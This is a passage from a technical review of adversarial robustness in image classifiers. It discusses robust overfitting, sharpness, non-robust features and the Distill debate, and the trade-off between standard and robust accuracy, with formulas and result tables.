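Other researchers have looked for the cause in the shape of the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of the network's weights. The weights that work best for the training images are never quite the best for new images. This mismatch does little harm if the loss changes slowly around the minimum that training finds, but when the minimum is sharp, even a small mismatch can make the loss on new images much higher.

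Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured sharpness by changing a network's weights $\theta$ at random and recording how much its loss under attack, $R$, went up:

$$\text{sharpness} = \text{average over random } \nu \text{ of } \big(R(\theta+\nu) - R(\theta)\big).$$

The random change $\nu$ could be up to half the size of the weights in each layer. Sharpness increased during training when robust overfitting began. Across many networks and training methods, the correlation between sharpness and robust loss on test images was 0.85.

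Networks can be trained for flatness directly. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) proposes shifting the weights slightly in the direction that most raises the loss under attack, and training the network to do well there too. In tests by Stutz and colleagues, this method had a final robust error of 54.3%, against 62.8% for ordinary adversarial training. But early stopping alone brought the ordinary network's error down to 54.6%, so the method mostly prevented the same damage that early stopping does.

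Flatness alone also doesn't guarantee low robust error. The flattest network among the main methods in the comparison, trained with an algorithm designed to find flat minima, had a robust error of 58.6%, while a slightly sharper network trained with additional unlabelled images had 48.9%. The correlation fell to 0.54 when the researchers measured sharpness in the worst direction instead of random ones, even though adversarial weight perturbation targets the worst direction. Sharpness is a useful warning sign of robust overfitting, but memorization could cause both the sharpness and the overfitting.

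### Training data that become harder to learn

In adversarial training, the attack changes along with the network, so the network trains on different attacked images in every epoch. Tian and Mao tested whether these images become harder to learn from. They saved copies of a network at different times during adversarial training and used each copy to produce attacked versions of the training and test images. For each copy, they then used ordinary training to train a new network from scratch on the attacked training images, and measured the new network's error on the test images attacked using the same copy.

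On CIFAR-10, the new networks had a test error of 3.6%, about the same as for unaltered images, when the altered images came from a copy saved before robust overfitting set in. When the images came from a copy saved afterward, the error was 23.9%. CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet showed the same pattern. On MNIST, where there was no robust overfitting, the error stayed low throughout. Stronger penalties on large weights reduced the robust generalization gap and the new networks' error together.

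The new networks started with random weights, so their errors can't come from anything the original network had memorized. The later images are themselves harder to generalize from. Tian and Mao link this to the directions in which the attacks change the images. As training goes on, the changes get smaller but their directions spread out, so similar images are changed in less similar ways. They proved a bound on generalization error that grows with this spread.

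The experiment can't show whether the harder images cause robust overfitting or result from it. A network that has memorized its training set may have an irregular decision boundary, in which case attacks on it would point in many directions.

### Attacking the wrong quantity

The attack in adversarial training is designed to maximize the loss, but robust accuracy depends only on whether the network's label is correct. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that robust overfitting comes from this mismatch. Suppose there are ten classes and an attack can produce one of two results. It can make the network assign nearly equal probability to all ten classes, with the correct one barely ahead, or it can make the network assign slightly more than 50% to a wrong class and slightly less than 50% to the correct one. The loss is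 about 2.3 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so an attacker who maximizes the loss chooses the first, even though only the second is a mistake.

The loss is an upper bound on the error, so training should reduce it, but an attacker that raises the loss doesn't necessarily raise the error. Robey and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a different goal from the network's. For each wrong class, their attack looks for the change to the input that puts that class furthest ahead of the correct one, then uses the most successful of these changes. The network still trains to reduce the usual loss, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The new attack takes more computation because it searches once for every wrong class.

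With ten attack steps, the robust accuracy of ordinary PGD training peaked at 46.7% and ended at 39.9%. The new method peaked at 45.7% and ended at 45.4%, so it offered no advantage over stopping ordinary training early. With twenty steps, the new method peaked at 50.0% and ended at 48.7%, but its standard accuracy was lower. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of attacking the wrong quantity. However, the method of Dong and colleagues nearly eliminates the effect while still attacking the usual loss, so correcting the mismatch is only one of several ways to prevent it.

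### Weight averaging and robust teachers

Weight averaging, which combines the weights from many points in training into one network, does little on its own to prevent robust overfitting. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, it reduced final robust error only from 62.8% to 60.0%. With early stopping, the error was 53.0%, slightly lower than with early stopping alone.

Distillation has given larger improvements. It trains a student network to match the class probabilities of a teacher network that is already robust. Dong and colleagues compared several remedies on a common design, including distillation combined with weight averaging. Under AutoAttack, this combination had a robust accuracy of 50.4% at its best and 49.8% at the end of training, compared with 47.7% and 41.8% for ordinary adversarial training.

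But more robust teachers often produce *less* robust students. Lee and Chung attribute this to the teacher's confidence on images that the student can't learn. A confident teacher puts the student under the same pressure to memorize as ordinary labels do. Across five distillation methods, students of a confident teacher lost an average of 7.2 points of robust accuracy after their peak and ended at 40.7% under AutoAttack, while students of an uncertain teacher lost 0.5 points and ended at 50.6%. The two teachers differed in other ways, but uncertainty on the hard images also predicted the students' robustness across a wide collection of published models. This is some of the best evidence for the memorization explanation, which correctly predicts a result that would otherwise be surprising.

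### How much of the difficulty is overfitting

In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, robust error exceeded standard error by 38.0 percentage points at the end of training and by 29.3 points when the network was most robust. Early stopping therefore removed less than a quarter of the difference. With early stopping, the difference was 28.8 points on SVHN and 24.6 on CIFAR-100. Even on ImageNet, where robust error rose sharply, it was 25.7 points.

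The gain from early stopping may understate the harm from memorization, because a network could begin to memorize hard images before its robust error starts to rise. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, early stopping raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.9 points over the network at the end of training. Their own method with early stopping raised it by 8.8 points, but about half of the test images remained vulnerable.

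The robust generalization gap can shrink much more than robust error on test images does. Stutz and colleagues found a gap of 52.1 points for ordinary adversarial training and only 6.1 points when they altered the training images with a wide range of automatically chosen transformations. Robust error on test images was 54.0% with these transformations, almost the same as the 54.6% achieved with early stopping. The gap shrank mostly because the network did worse on its training set, where robust error rose from 10.7% to 47.9%.

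A large gap can also remain when there is hardly any robust overfitting. The students of the uncertain teacher lost only half a point of robust accuracy after their peak, but it was still 28 points lower on test images than on training images. Training on large amounts of synthetic data has since reduced robust error well below what early stopping can achieve. For the CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues, stopping at the best possible time still left three times as many errors under attack as on unaltered images.

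## The view that models rely on predictive but brittle features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they have learned real patterns in the data, rather than because of faults such as overfitting or noisy weights, which better training or more data might repair. Images contain patterns that predict the labels of new images very well but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, so the network relies on these patterns as well as on the ones that people recognize, such as ears or a tail.

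### Useful, robust and non-robust features

For a task with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. Ilyas and colleagues scale every feature so that its average is 0 and the average of its square is 1. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it is correlated with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho,$$

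where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data distribution. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it stays correlated with the label when an attacker picks the worst permitted version of every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' \in B(x)} y \cdot f(x')\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ well above zero but fails the second even for $\gamma = 0$. Such a feature normally points to the right class, but an attack makes it point to the wrong one on average.

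In Nakkiran's artificial problem with 10,000 weakly predictive coordinates, the sum of the coordinates, suitably scaled, has a correlation of 0.89 with the label. Under attack this falls to about −21, so the sum is a non-robust feature. The sum of the rounded coordinates keeps a correlation of 0.89 under attack, so it is a robust feature.

A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. In a deep network, the features are the values in the last layer before the class scores. Ordinary training selects features only by how useful they are. Adversarial training also penalizes the network for relying on features that an attacker can reverse.

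### A training set without brittle features

If brittle features in the data make networks vulnerable, then removing those features from the training set should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to select them:

1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5.
2. Run a training image through it and record the values in its last hidden layer.
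3. Take another training image at random and adjust its pixels, in 1,000 small steps, until it produces nearly the same values in that layer.
4. Give the adjusted image the label of the image from step 2.
5. Repeat this for the whole training set, then train a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way.

The starting image in step 3 is unrelated to the label, so any feature that the robust network ignores should be useless for predicting the new dataset's labels. As a control, the researchers built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary network. They tested all the networks on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

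| Training method and data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images built from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images built from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

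Ordinary training therefore produces a partly robust network when the dataset is suitable, so the training method cannot be the only cause of vulnerability. But the network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. At the 0.25 limit, a network trained on such images had 77.3% robust accuracy on its training set, 62.5% on test images adjusted in the same way, and 48.3% on the original test images. Even after the filtering, the robust generalization gap between the training set and the adjusted test images was about 15 points.

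### Training on mislabelled images

The second experiment tested whether brittle features are useful on their own:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image. In one version of the experiment the target is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so that every dog gets the target "frog".
3. Use PGD to make a small change to the image, so that the network classifies it as the target.
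4. Label the altered image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels. In the fixed-target version, a network that learned from the visible content would label new images of dogs as frogs and get almost everything wrong. The experiment used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

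| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks scored far above the 10% accuracy expected from guessing on CIFAR-10, even though the visible content of their training images was useless or misleading. The small changes must therefore have contained information about what the target classes look like. If PGD had only exploited accidents of the first network's training, learning from its changes would not have helped with real images.

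Both the visible content and the faint changes predicted the fixed-target network's training labels well, so the network could have learned to use either. It gave 43.7% of test images their true label and only 16.2% the label one class further on, so it relied more on the faint changes. When Ilyas and colleagues made the altered images with a robust network instead, the result reversed. A network trained on those images gave 5.8% of test images their true label and 65.5% the label one class further on.

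### Why brittle features make robust learning harder

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a mathematical model in which brittle features are directions along which the data barely vary. Suppose two classes have Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 along one coordinate and 0.01 along another, and their centres are equally far apart along both. The best classifier divides by the variance, so it gives the second coordinate 100 times as much weight. This works for ordinary data because the second coordinate is very reliable. But an attacker with an $\ell_2$ limit can move an input just as far along the second coordinate as along the first.

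For weak attacks and a slightly simplified attacker, the researchers proved that robust training acts as if each variance $s$ were

$$\frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}},$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the strength of the attack. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, the two variances become about 1.19 and 0.14, and the second coordinate gets only about 9 times as much weight as the first. The robust classifier makes less use of its most reliable evidence, which costs it some accuracy on unaltered inputs.

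Ilyas and colleagues point out that adversarial training has to discard non-robust features, so each example contains less usable information and the network needs more examples. This connects brittle features to the sample-size explanation. It also fits the results of Prach and Lampert, who found that networks generalize well from the faint components of CIFAR-10 images but poorly from the strongest ones. Brittle features directly explain why ordinary networks fail under attack, but they explain the robust generalization gap only if the remaining features are also harder to learn from a limited dataset.

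### Transfer between networks

If brittle features are properties of the data, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones, and a change that reverses those features should fool all of them. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer, even between networks whose training sets share no images.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five different designs on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the ordinary versions of the designs that, after this training, were most accurate on real test images. This would be expected if both results depend on how many brittle features a design shares with the ResNet-50. However, five designs are a small sample, and networks could share weaknesses for other reasons. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes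 adversarial examples to interference between features in networks that represent more features than they have neurons.

### Could visible features explain the result?

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published several responses to the work, with replies from the original team. One concern was that the new network might be learning ordinary, visible features from the altered images after all. Suppose that a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. If the target labels are random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them, but the attack always shifts it towards the target, creating a correlation of 0.1 that a network could learn from.

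Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect using ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model trained on only these features of the random-target images reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. This is a lower bound on the leakage, since more complicated robust features might leak more. On the fixed-target images, the same procedure gave 6.8%, which is below chance. In the cat and dog example, fixed targets would leave the feature's correlation with the new label at −0.9, so relying on the visible content would reduce test accuracy. The 63.3% result on random targets therefore partly reflects robust features, but Goh found no evidence that leakage contributed to the 43.7% result on fixed targets.

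The formal definition has a similar weakness. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh constructed a feature by combining a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. The combination counts as useful and non-robust, although only its robust part predicts anything. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that such features could not have produced their fixed-target result, because the attack would have reversed only the useless part and the new network would have learned to associate the useful part with the wrong label.

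Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the experiment was a kind of distillation, which can work even when the teacher network's outputs are wrong. In one of his experiments, a network learned to recognize MNIST digits by training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. Engstrom and colleagues accept that the new network learns the first network's features, but they consider this a restatement of their own hypothesis, because imitating those features would not produce an accurate classifier if they were useless on real images.

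### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial examples carry no useful features. His attack looks for a change that fools one network $f$ but not ten others, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, which have the same design but different random starting weights. For an image with correct label $y$ and target $t$, it minimizes

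$$\text{loss}(f, x', t) + \text{average over } i \text{ of } \text{loss}(f_i, x', y).$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other networks predicting the right one. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these images on CIFAR-10, using an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Success against $f$ | Transfer to a new network | True labels learned | Shifted labels learned |
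|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The last two columns give the new network's accuracy on unaltered test images, scored by their true labels and by labels shifted by one class. Images from Nakkiran's attack fooled $f$ almost every time, but the new network learned hardly anything from them except to match the visible content with the wrong label. This result also counts against a simple version of the distillation objection, because the images matched the outputs of $f$ just as well as the PGD images did.

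Even with ordinary PGD, the new network learned the shifted labels better than the true ones. Ilyas and colleagues, whose attack had an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, had found the opposite. Networks can learn from brittle features in both settings, but whether they rely more on these than on visible features seems to depend on the attack.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that if some do, repairing accidental flaws in networks would not eliminate vulnerability. They also noted that Nakkiran's result strengthens the connection between features and transfer, because the examples that did not transfer were also useless for training. When they added his dataset to their comparison of five designs, it fitted the same trend.

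In another example, every image is either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with slight noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of the images. A simple linear classifier can withstand $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The data contain no direction that is naturally easy to attack, so the fragility came from memorizing wrong labels, as in the law of robustness.

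Nakkiran also considers the formal definition nearly empty, because every distribution has non-robust features under it. Each robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on all ordinary data. The two sums in the 10,000-coordinate example are such a pair. Every unaltered coordinate is already +1 or −1, so rounding makes no difference until an attacker changes one. Whether a network uses a robust feature therefore depends on how it computes the feature as well as on the data.

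The original experiment also implies a way to sabotage training. If a network can learn the true classes from images altered towards the next class and labelled with it, then a network trained on the same images with their correct labels should give labels that are one class off. Nakkiran calculates that changing every CIFAR-10 training image by at most 0.5 in Euclidean distance could make the trained network give these shifted labels 43.7% of the time.

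### How often attacks exploit shared features

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how common each of the two kinds of adversarial example is by testing each example on four other networks with the same design and training as the attacked one. They measured how much the four networks' average output changed between the original image and the altered one, then divided that by the typical difference in output between real images from the same two classes. A score near 1 means that the alteration changes the four networks' output about as much as replacing, say, a real cat image with a real dog image. A score near 0 means that the alteration affects only the attacked network, and they call such an example an adversarial bug.

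They first checked that the score measures something meaningful. Adversarial examples from ordinary PGD kept their wrong label 95% of the time after random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, much as a real image keeps its label. Examples from Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label 86% of the time. When they repeated the relabelling experiments, ordinary PGD images gave 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets, while images from Nakkiran's method gave 11.3% and 7.8%.

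The next table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1. The middle column gives results for sharpness-aware minimization, a training method designed to find flat minima by making the network withstand small changes to its weights.

| $\ell_\infty$ limit | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
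| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Weak attacks on the ordinary network mostly found bugs, but at the usual limit of 8/255 nearly all successful attacks changed features that the other networks also used. For the adversarially trained network, however, more than a third of the successful attacks at 8/255 hardly affected the other networks, so shared features cannot explain all the errors that remain after adversarial training.

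Sharpness-aware training reduced the number of bugs but did not make the features more robust. An attacker needed an average $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.013, or about 3/255, to alter the features of either an ordinary or a sharpness-aware network, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained one. Flat minima and robust features therefore seem to protect against different weaknesses.

Crawford and colleagues' score counts any weakness shared by similar networks as a feature of the data, even if the networks share it for some other reason. The cut-off of 0.1 is also arbitrary, and the researchers expect most examples to lie on a continuum. Still, the retraining results leave little doubt that networks learn and use predictive, non-robust features, but Nakkiran's attack shows that some adversarial examples have another source.

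### Whether the features are in the data or the network

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether brittle features are useful outside supervised learning (training with labels). They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using the method of the first experiment, then trained networks on them without labels in three ways. Contrastive learning teaches a network to recognize that two altered copies came from the same image. Masked image modelling teaches it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion teaches it to remove noise. They then used a linear classifier on top of each network to measure how much the network had learned about the classes.

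Li and colleagues divided each method's accuracy on each dataset by its accuracy on the original images. The lowest ratio across supervised learning and the three other methods was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. The researchers conclude that brittle features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

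This narrows the original claim more than it refutes it. Ilyas and colleagues defined a feature's usefulness by its correlation with labels, and training without labels does not directly encourage a network to learn patterns that are mainly useful for predicting them. But the transfer results do show that a feature in the data can fool a network only if the network's training method encourages learning that feature.

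The robust dataset has a related problem. Li and colleagues trained networks on such data in the ordinary way and found robust accuracy under AutoAttack of only 18.9% at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 in one case and 12.4% at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 in another. They suspect that robust features alone cannot protect a network. Crawford and colleagues found a similar shortfall at 8/255, where a network trained on a robust dataset had 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Only about 10% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1, so the attacks were mostly exploiting shared brittle features that the dataset was supposed to exclude, rather than bugs.

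Their explanation is that a network can compute a robust-looking pattern from many brittle ones. The adversarially trained network responds stably to that pattern, but nothing in ordinary training on the same images makes a new network do so. The two sums in Nakkiran's problem differ in this way. Filtering a dataset therefore can't fully replace adversarial training, because the dataset doesn't determine how a network computes its features.

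The philosopher Cameron Buckner has asked whether brittle features are real properties of objects that people do not see, or artefacts of deep learning. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he compares them to lens flares, which the camera produces but which can still be useful for prediction. The relabelling experiments cannot show which is true, because they measure whether features are useful on new images.

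### Medical images and unaltered photographs

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, 2026) ran the random-target experiment on five medical tasks, using 32-by-32-pixel images and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255. Networks trained only on the relabelled images did clearly better than chance on all five. Their balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, was 59.2% on a tissue-classification task where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on a two-class pneumonia task. Because the targets were random, leakage of robust features could account for part of the result on tasks with more than two classes.

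Adversarial training on the original medical images lowered balanced accuracy by 2 to 12 points, which suggests that brittle features contribute to ordinary performance. But these features can be unreliable even without an attacker. When Mouton and colleagues degraded the test images with blur, noise, compression and similar changes, the adversarially trained networks outperformed the ordinarily trained ones on every task except pneumonia. On degraded retinal scans, balanced accuracy was 27.7% with ordinary training and 60.9% with adversarial training. Training the ordinary networks on degraded images might have narrowed this difference, but the researchers did not try it.

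Brittle features may also cause errors on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. In one comparison, 2,140 images (4.3%) were misclassified only by the ordinary network and 5,002 only by the robust one. Across 17 robust networks of several designs, the share of images that only the ordinary network misclassified ranged from about 3% to 5%.

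To find out whether fine detail was responsible, the researchers removed it with a filter. The ordinary network then classified 31.8% of the 2,140 images correctly. However, they had selected these images because the ordinary network got them wrong, so any change that reshuffled its answers would have raised its accuracy. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of the images from the group and added 873 others. Many of the images are probably borderline cases.

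The misleading detail also seems to work only in its original photograph. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted it onto other photographs that both networks had classified correctly, the ordinary network made the same mistake in 0.17% of cases. The affected images also varied widely between network designs, usually overlapping by less than 15%. By contrast, the patterns in the relabelling experiments carried over between image sets and between networks.

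## The view that accuracy and robustness conflict

Brittle features help ordinary networks classify new images, so a network that stops using them should lose some standard accuracy. Some theorists argue that for some data no classifier can have both high standard and high robust accuracy. Others attribute the conflict to the learning method, which may fail to find a classifier that has both. The definition of robustness can also create a conflict if it covers changes that alter an input's true label, because a robust classifier must then give the changed input its old label, which is now wrong. More data or better training could remove a conflict caused by the learning method, but not one caused by the data distribution or the definition.

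### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which the conflict is unavoidable. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, for instance 0.95, and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

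Suppose $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that maximizes standard accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$ can subtract $0.06y$ from every weak feature. This moves their means from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which gives them the distribution of the other class. A classifier that averages the weak features is then right only 0.1% of the time. The attacker cannot change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

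Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces this choice. If its standard error is at most $\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p = 0.95$, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

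The proof relies on attacked inputs looking like ordinary inputs of the other class. Let $e_R$ be a classifier's error rate on unaltered examples whose strong feature is right, and $e_W$ its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Then

$$\text{standard error} = p\,e_R + (1-p)\,e_W .$$

Take an example of class $+1$ whose strong feature is right. After the attack, the strong feature is still $+1$, but the weak features look like those of class $-1$. An unaltered example of class $-1$ with a wrong strong feature looks exactly the same. To label the attacked example correctly, the classifier must answer $+1$, which would be an error on the unaltered one. Its accuracy on such attacked examples is therefore $e_W$. By the same reasoning, its accuracy is $e_R$ on attacked examples whose strong feature is wrong, so

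$$\text{accuracy under this attack} = p\,e_W + (1-p)\,e_R .$$

Since $p$ is at least one half, this is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the standard error. Other attacks might reduce accuracy further, so robust accuracy cannot exceed this bound.

For example, suppose a classifier follows the weak features four times out of five when they disagree with the strong one. If we ignore the rare cases in which the weak features are jointly wrong, the classifier errs on one fifth of the 5% of examples whose strong feature is wrong, so its standard accuracy is 99%. The attack makes the weak features disagree with the strong one on the other 95% of examples, and the classifier gets only a fifth of those right, or 19% of all examples.

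### Why more data does not help

The proof applies to every classifier, including one built with full knowledge of the distribution, so the conflict does not depend on the number of training examples. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, a classifier can achieve both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy if the training set is large enough.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the training method matters even with unlimited data. When the weak features are slightly stronger, a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way has more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, the classifier ignores the weak features and has 95% accuracy on both measures.

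In October 2026, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* showed a similar permanent loss of standard accuracy in simplified transformers that learn a task from examples in their input. After adversarial training on enough tasks, and with enough examples of a new one, these transformers approach the lowest robust error that any classifier could have. But they can still have lower standard accuracy than ordinarily trained transformers, even with unlimited tasks and examples. Ordinarily trained transformers generally don't reach the lowest robust error, however much data they are given.

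As in the model of Ilyas and colleagues, the robust classifier loses standard accuracy because it gives less weight to features that barely vary. If feature $i$ has average strength $\mu_i$ and variance $\lambda_i$, its best weight is $\mu_i/\lambda_i$ without an attacker and $\mu_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$ against an $\ell_2$ attacker, where $\tau$ grows with how far the attacker can move an input. Suppose one feature has strength 1 and variance 1, another has strength 0.3 and variance 0.01, and the attacker can move an input by up to 0.58. Without an attacker, the best classifier gives the second feature 30 times as much weight as the first, and has 99.9% standard accuracy but only 0.9% robust accuracy. Under attack, the best classifier gives the second feature about 0.6 times as much weight as the first, and has 88% standard accuracy and 69% robust accuracy.

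The same paper reports that adversarial training lowered standard accuracy on photographs when more realistic transformers had to tell apart pairs of classes absent from their training. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, standard accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%, while robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, another photo dataset, standard accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%.

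With unlimited data, robust training does not always reduce standard accuracy. In the Gaussian problem that Chen and colleagues studied, the loss of accuracy eventually disappears as data grows if every feature is stronger than $\varepsilon$. Whether the loss persists for photographs therefore depends on whether they contain important features that are too weak to survive an attack, which is an empirical question.

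### Standard error plus boundary error

TRADES, the training method that Rice and colleagues compared with PGD training, lets its user choose a balance between accuracy and robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, based it on a simple decomposition:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{standard error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

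Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a standard error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2% under their strongest attack, so its boundary error was 41.5%.

This equation holds for every classifier and does not by itself imply a conflict, since both terms could be zero. A conflict arises only if reducing one term increases the other. Clarysse and colleagues use a similar decomposition to explain why adversarial training can lower robust accuracy when data are scarce. In their experiments, training against stronger attacks reduced the classifier's susceptibility to changes but increased standard error by more.

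TRADES replaces each kind of error with a loss that training can reduce:

$$\min_\theta \; \text{average over } (x,y) \text{ of } \Big[\text{loss}\big(f(x),y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'\in B(x)} \text{loss}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct labels on unaltered inputs. The second penalizes any difference between the network's outputs for the original and the altered input. It doesn't involve the correct label, so it can also use unlabelled images. A larger $1/\lambda$ puts more weight on robustness. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect under a PGD attack, with $\varepsilon$ at about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST:

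| $1/\lambda$ | CIFAR-10 standard accuracy | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | MNIST standard accuracy | MNIST robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up more standard accuracy as the weight increases. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers standard accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, the loss in standard accuracy is negligible throughout.

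*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) discusses a flaw in the penalty, which pulls the two outputs together even when the network has misclassified the original image. Such an image already counts towards standard error and adds nothing to boundary error, so the penalty can only make the network's wrong answer more stable.

### When a perturbation changes the true label

To illustrate the conflict, Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The correct label is $-1$ from 0 to $\varepsilon$, $+1$ from $\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$, and so on in alternating strips. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has a standard error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can move any input into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always outputs $+1$ has a standard error of 50% and a robust error of 50%.

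The attacker in this example moves each input to a point where the other label is correct. The perfect classifier labels the new point correctly, but its answer counts as a robust error because the definition keeps the original label. The conflict would disappear if the perturbation set excluded changes that alter the true label.

The model of Tsipras and colleagues is a less clear-cut case. It draws the label first and then generates the features from it, so the attacker never changes the label, but the attack does change which label the features support. In the example with 10,000 weak features, a typical attacked input whose strong feature is right still supports the wrong label by odds of more than three million to one, for an observer who doesn't know about the attack. A classifier can resist the attack only by ignoring evidence that is nearly always correct on ordinary inputs.

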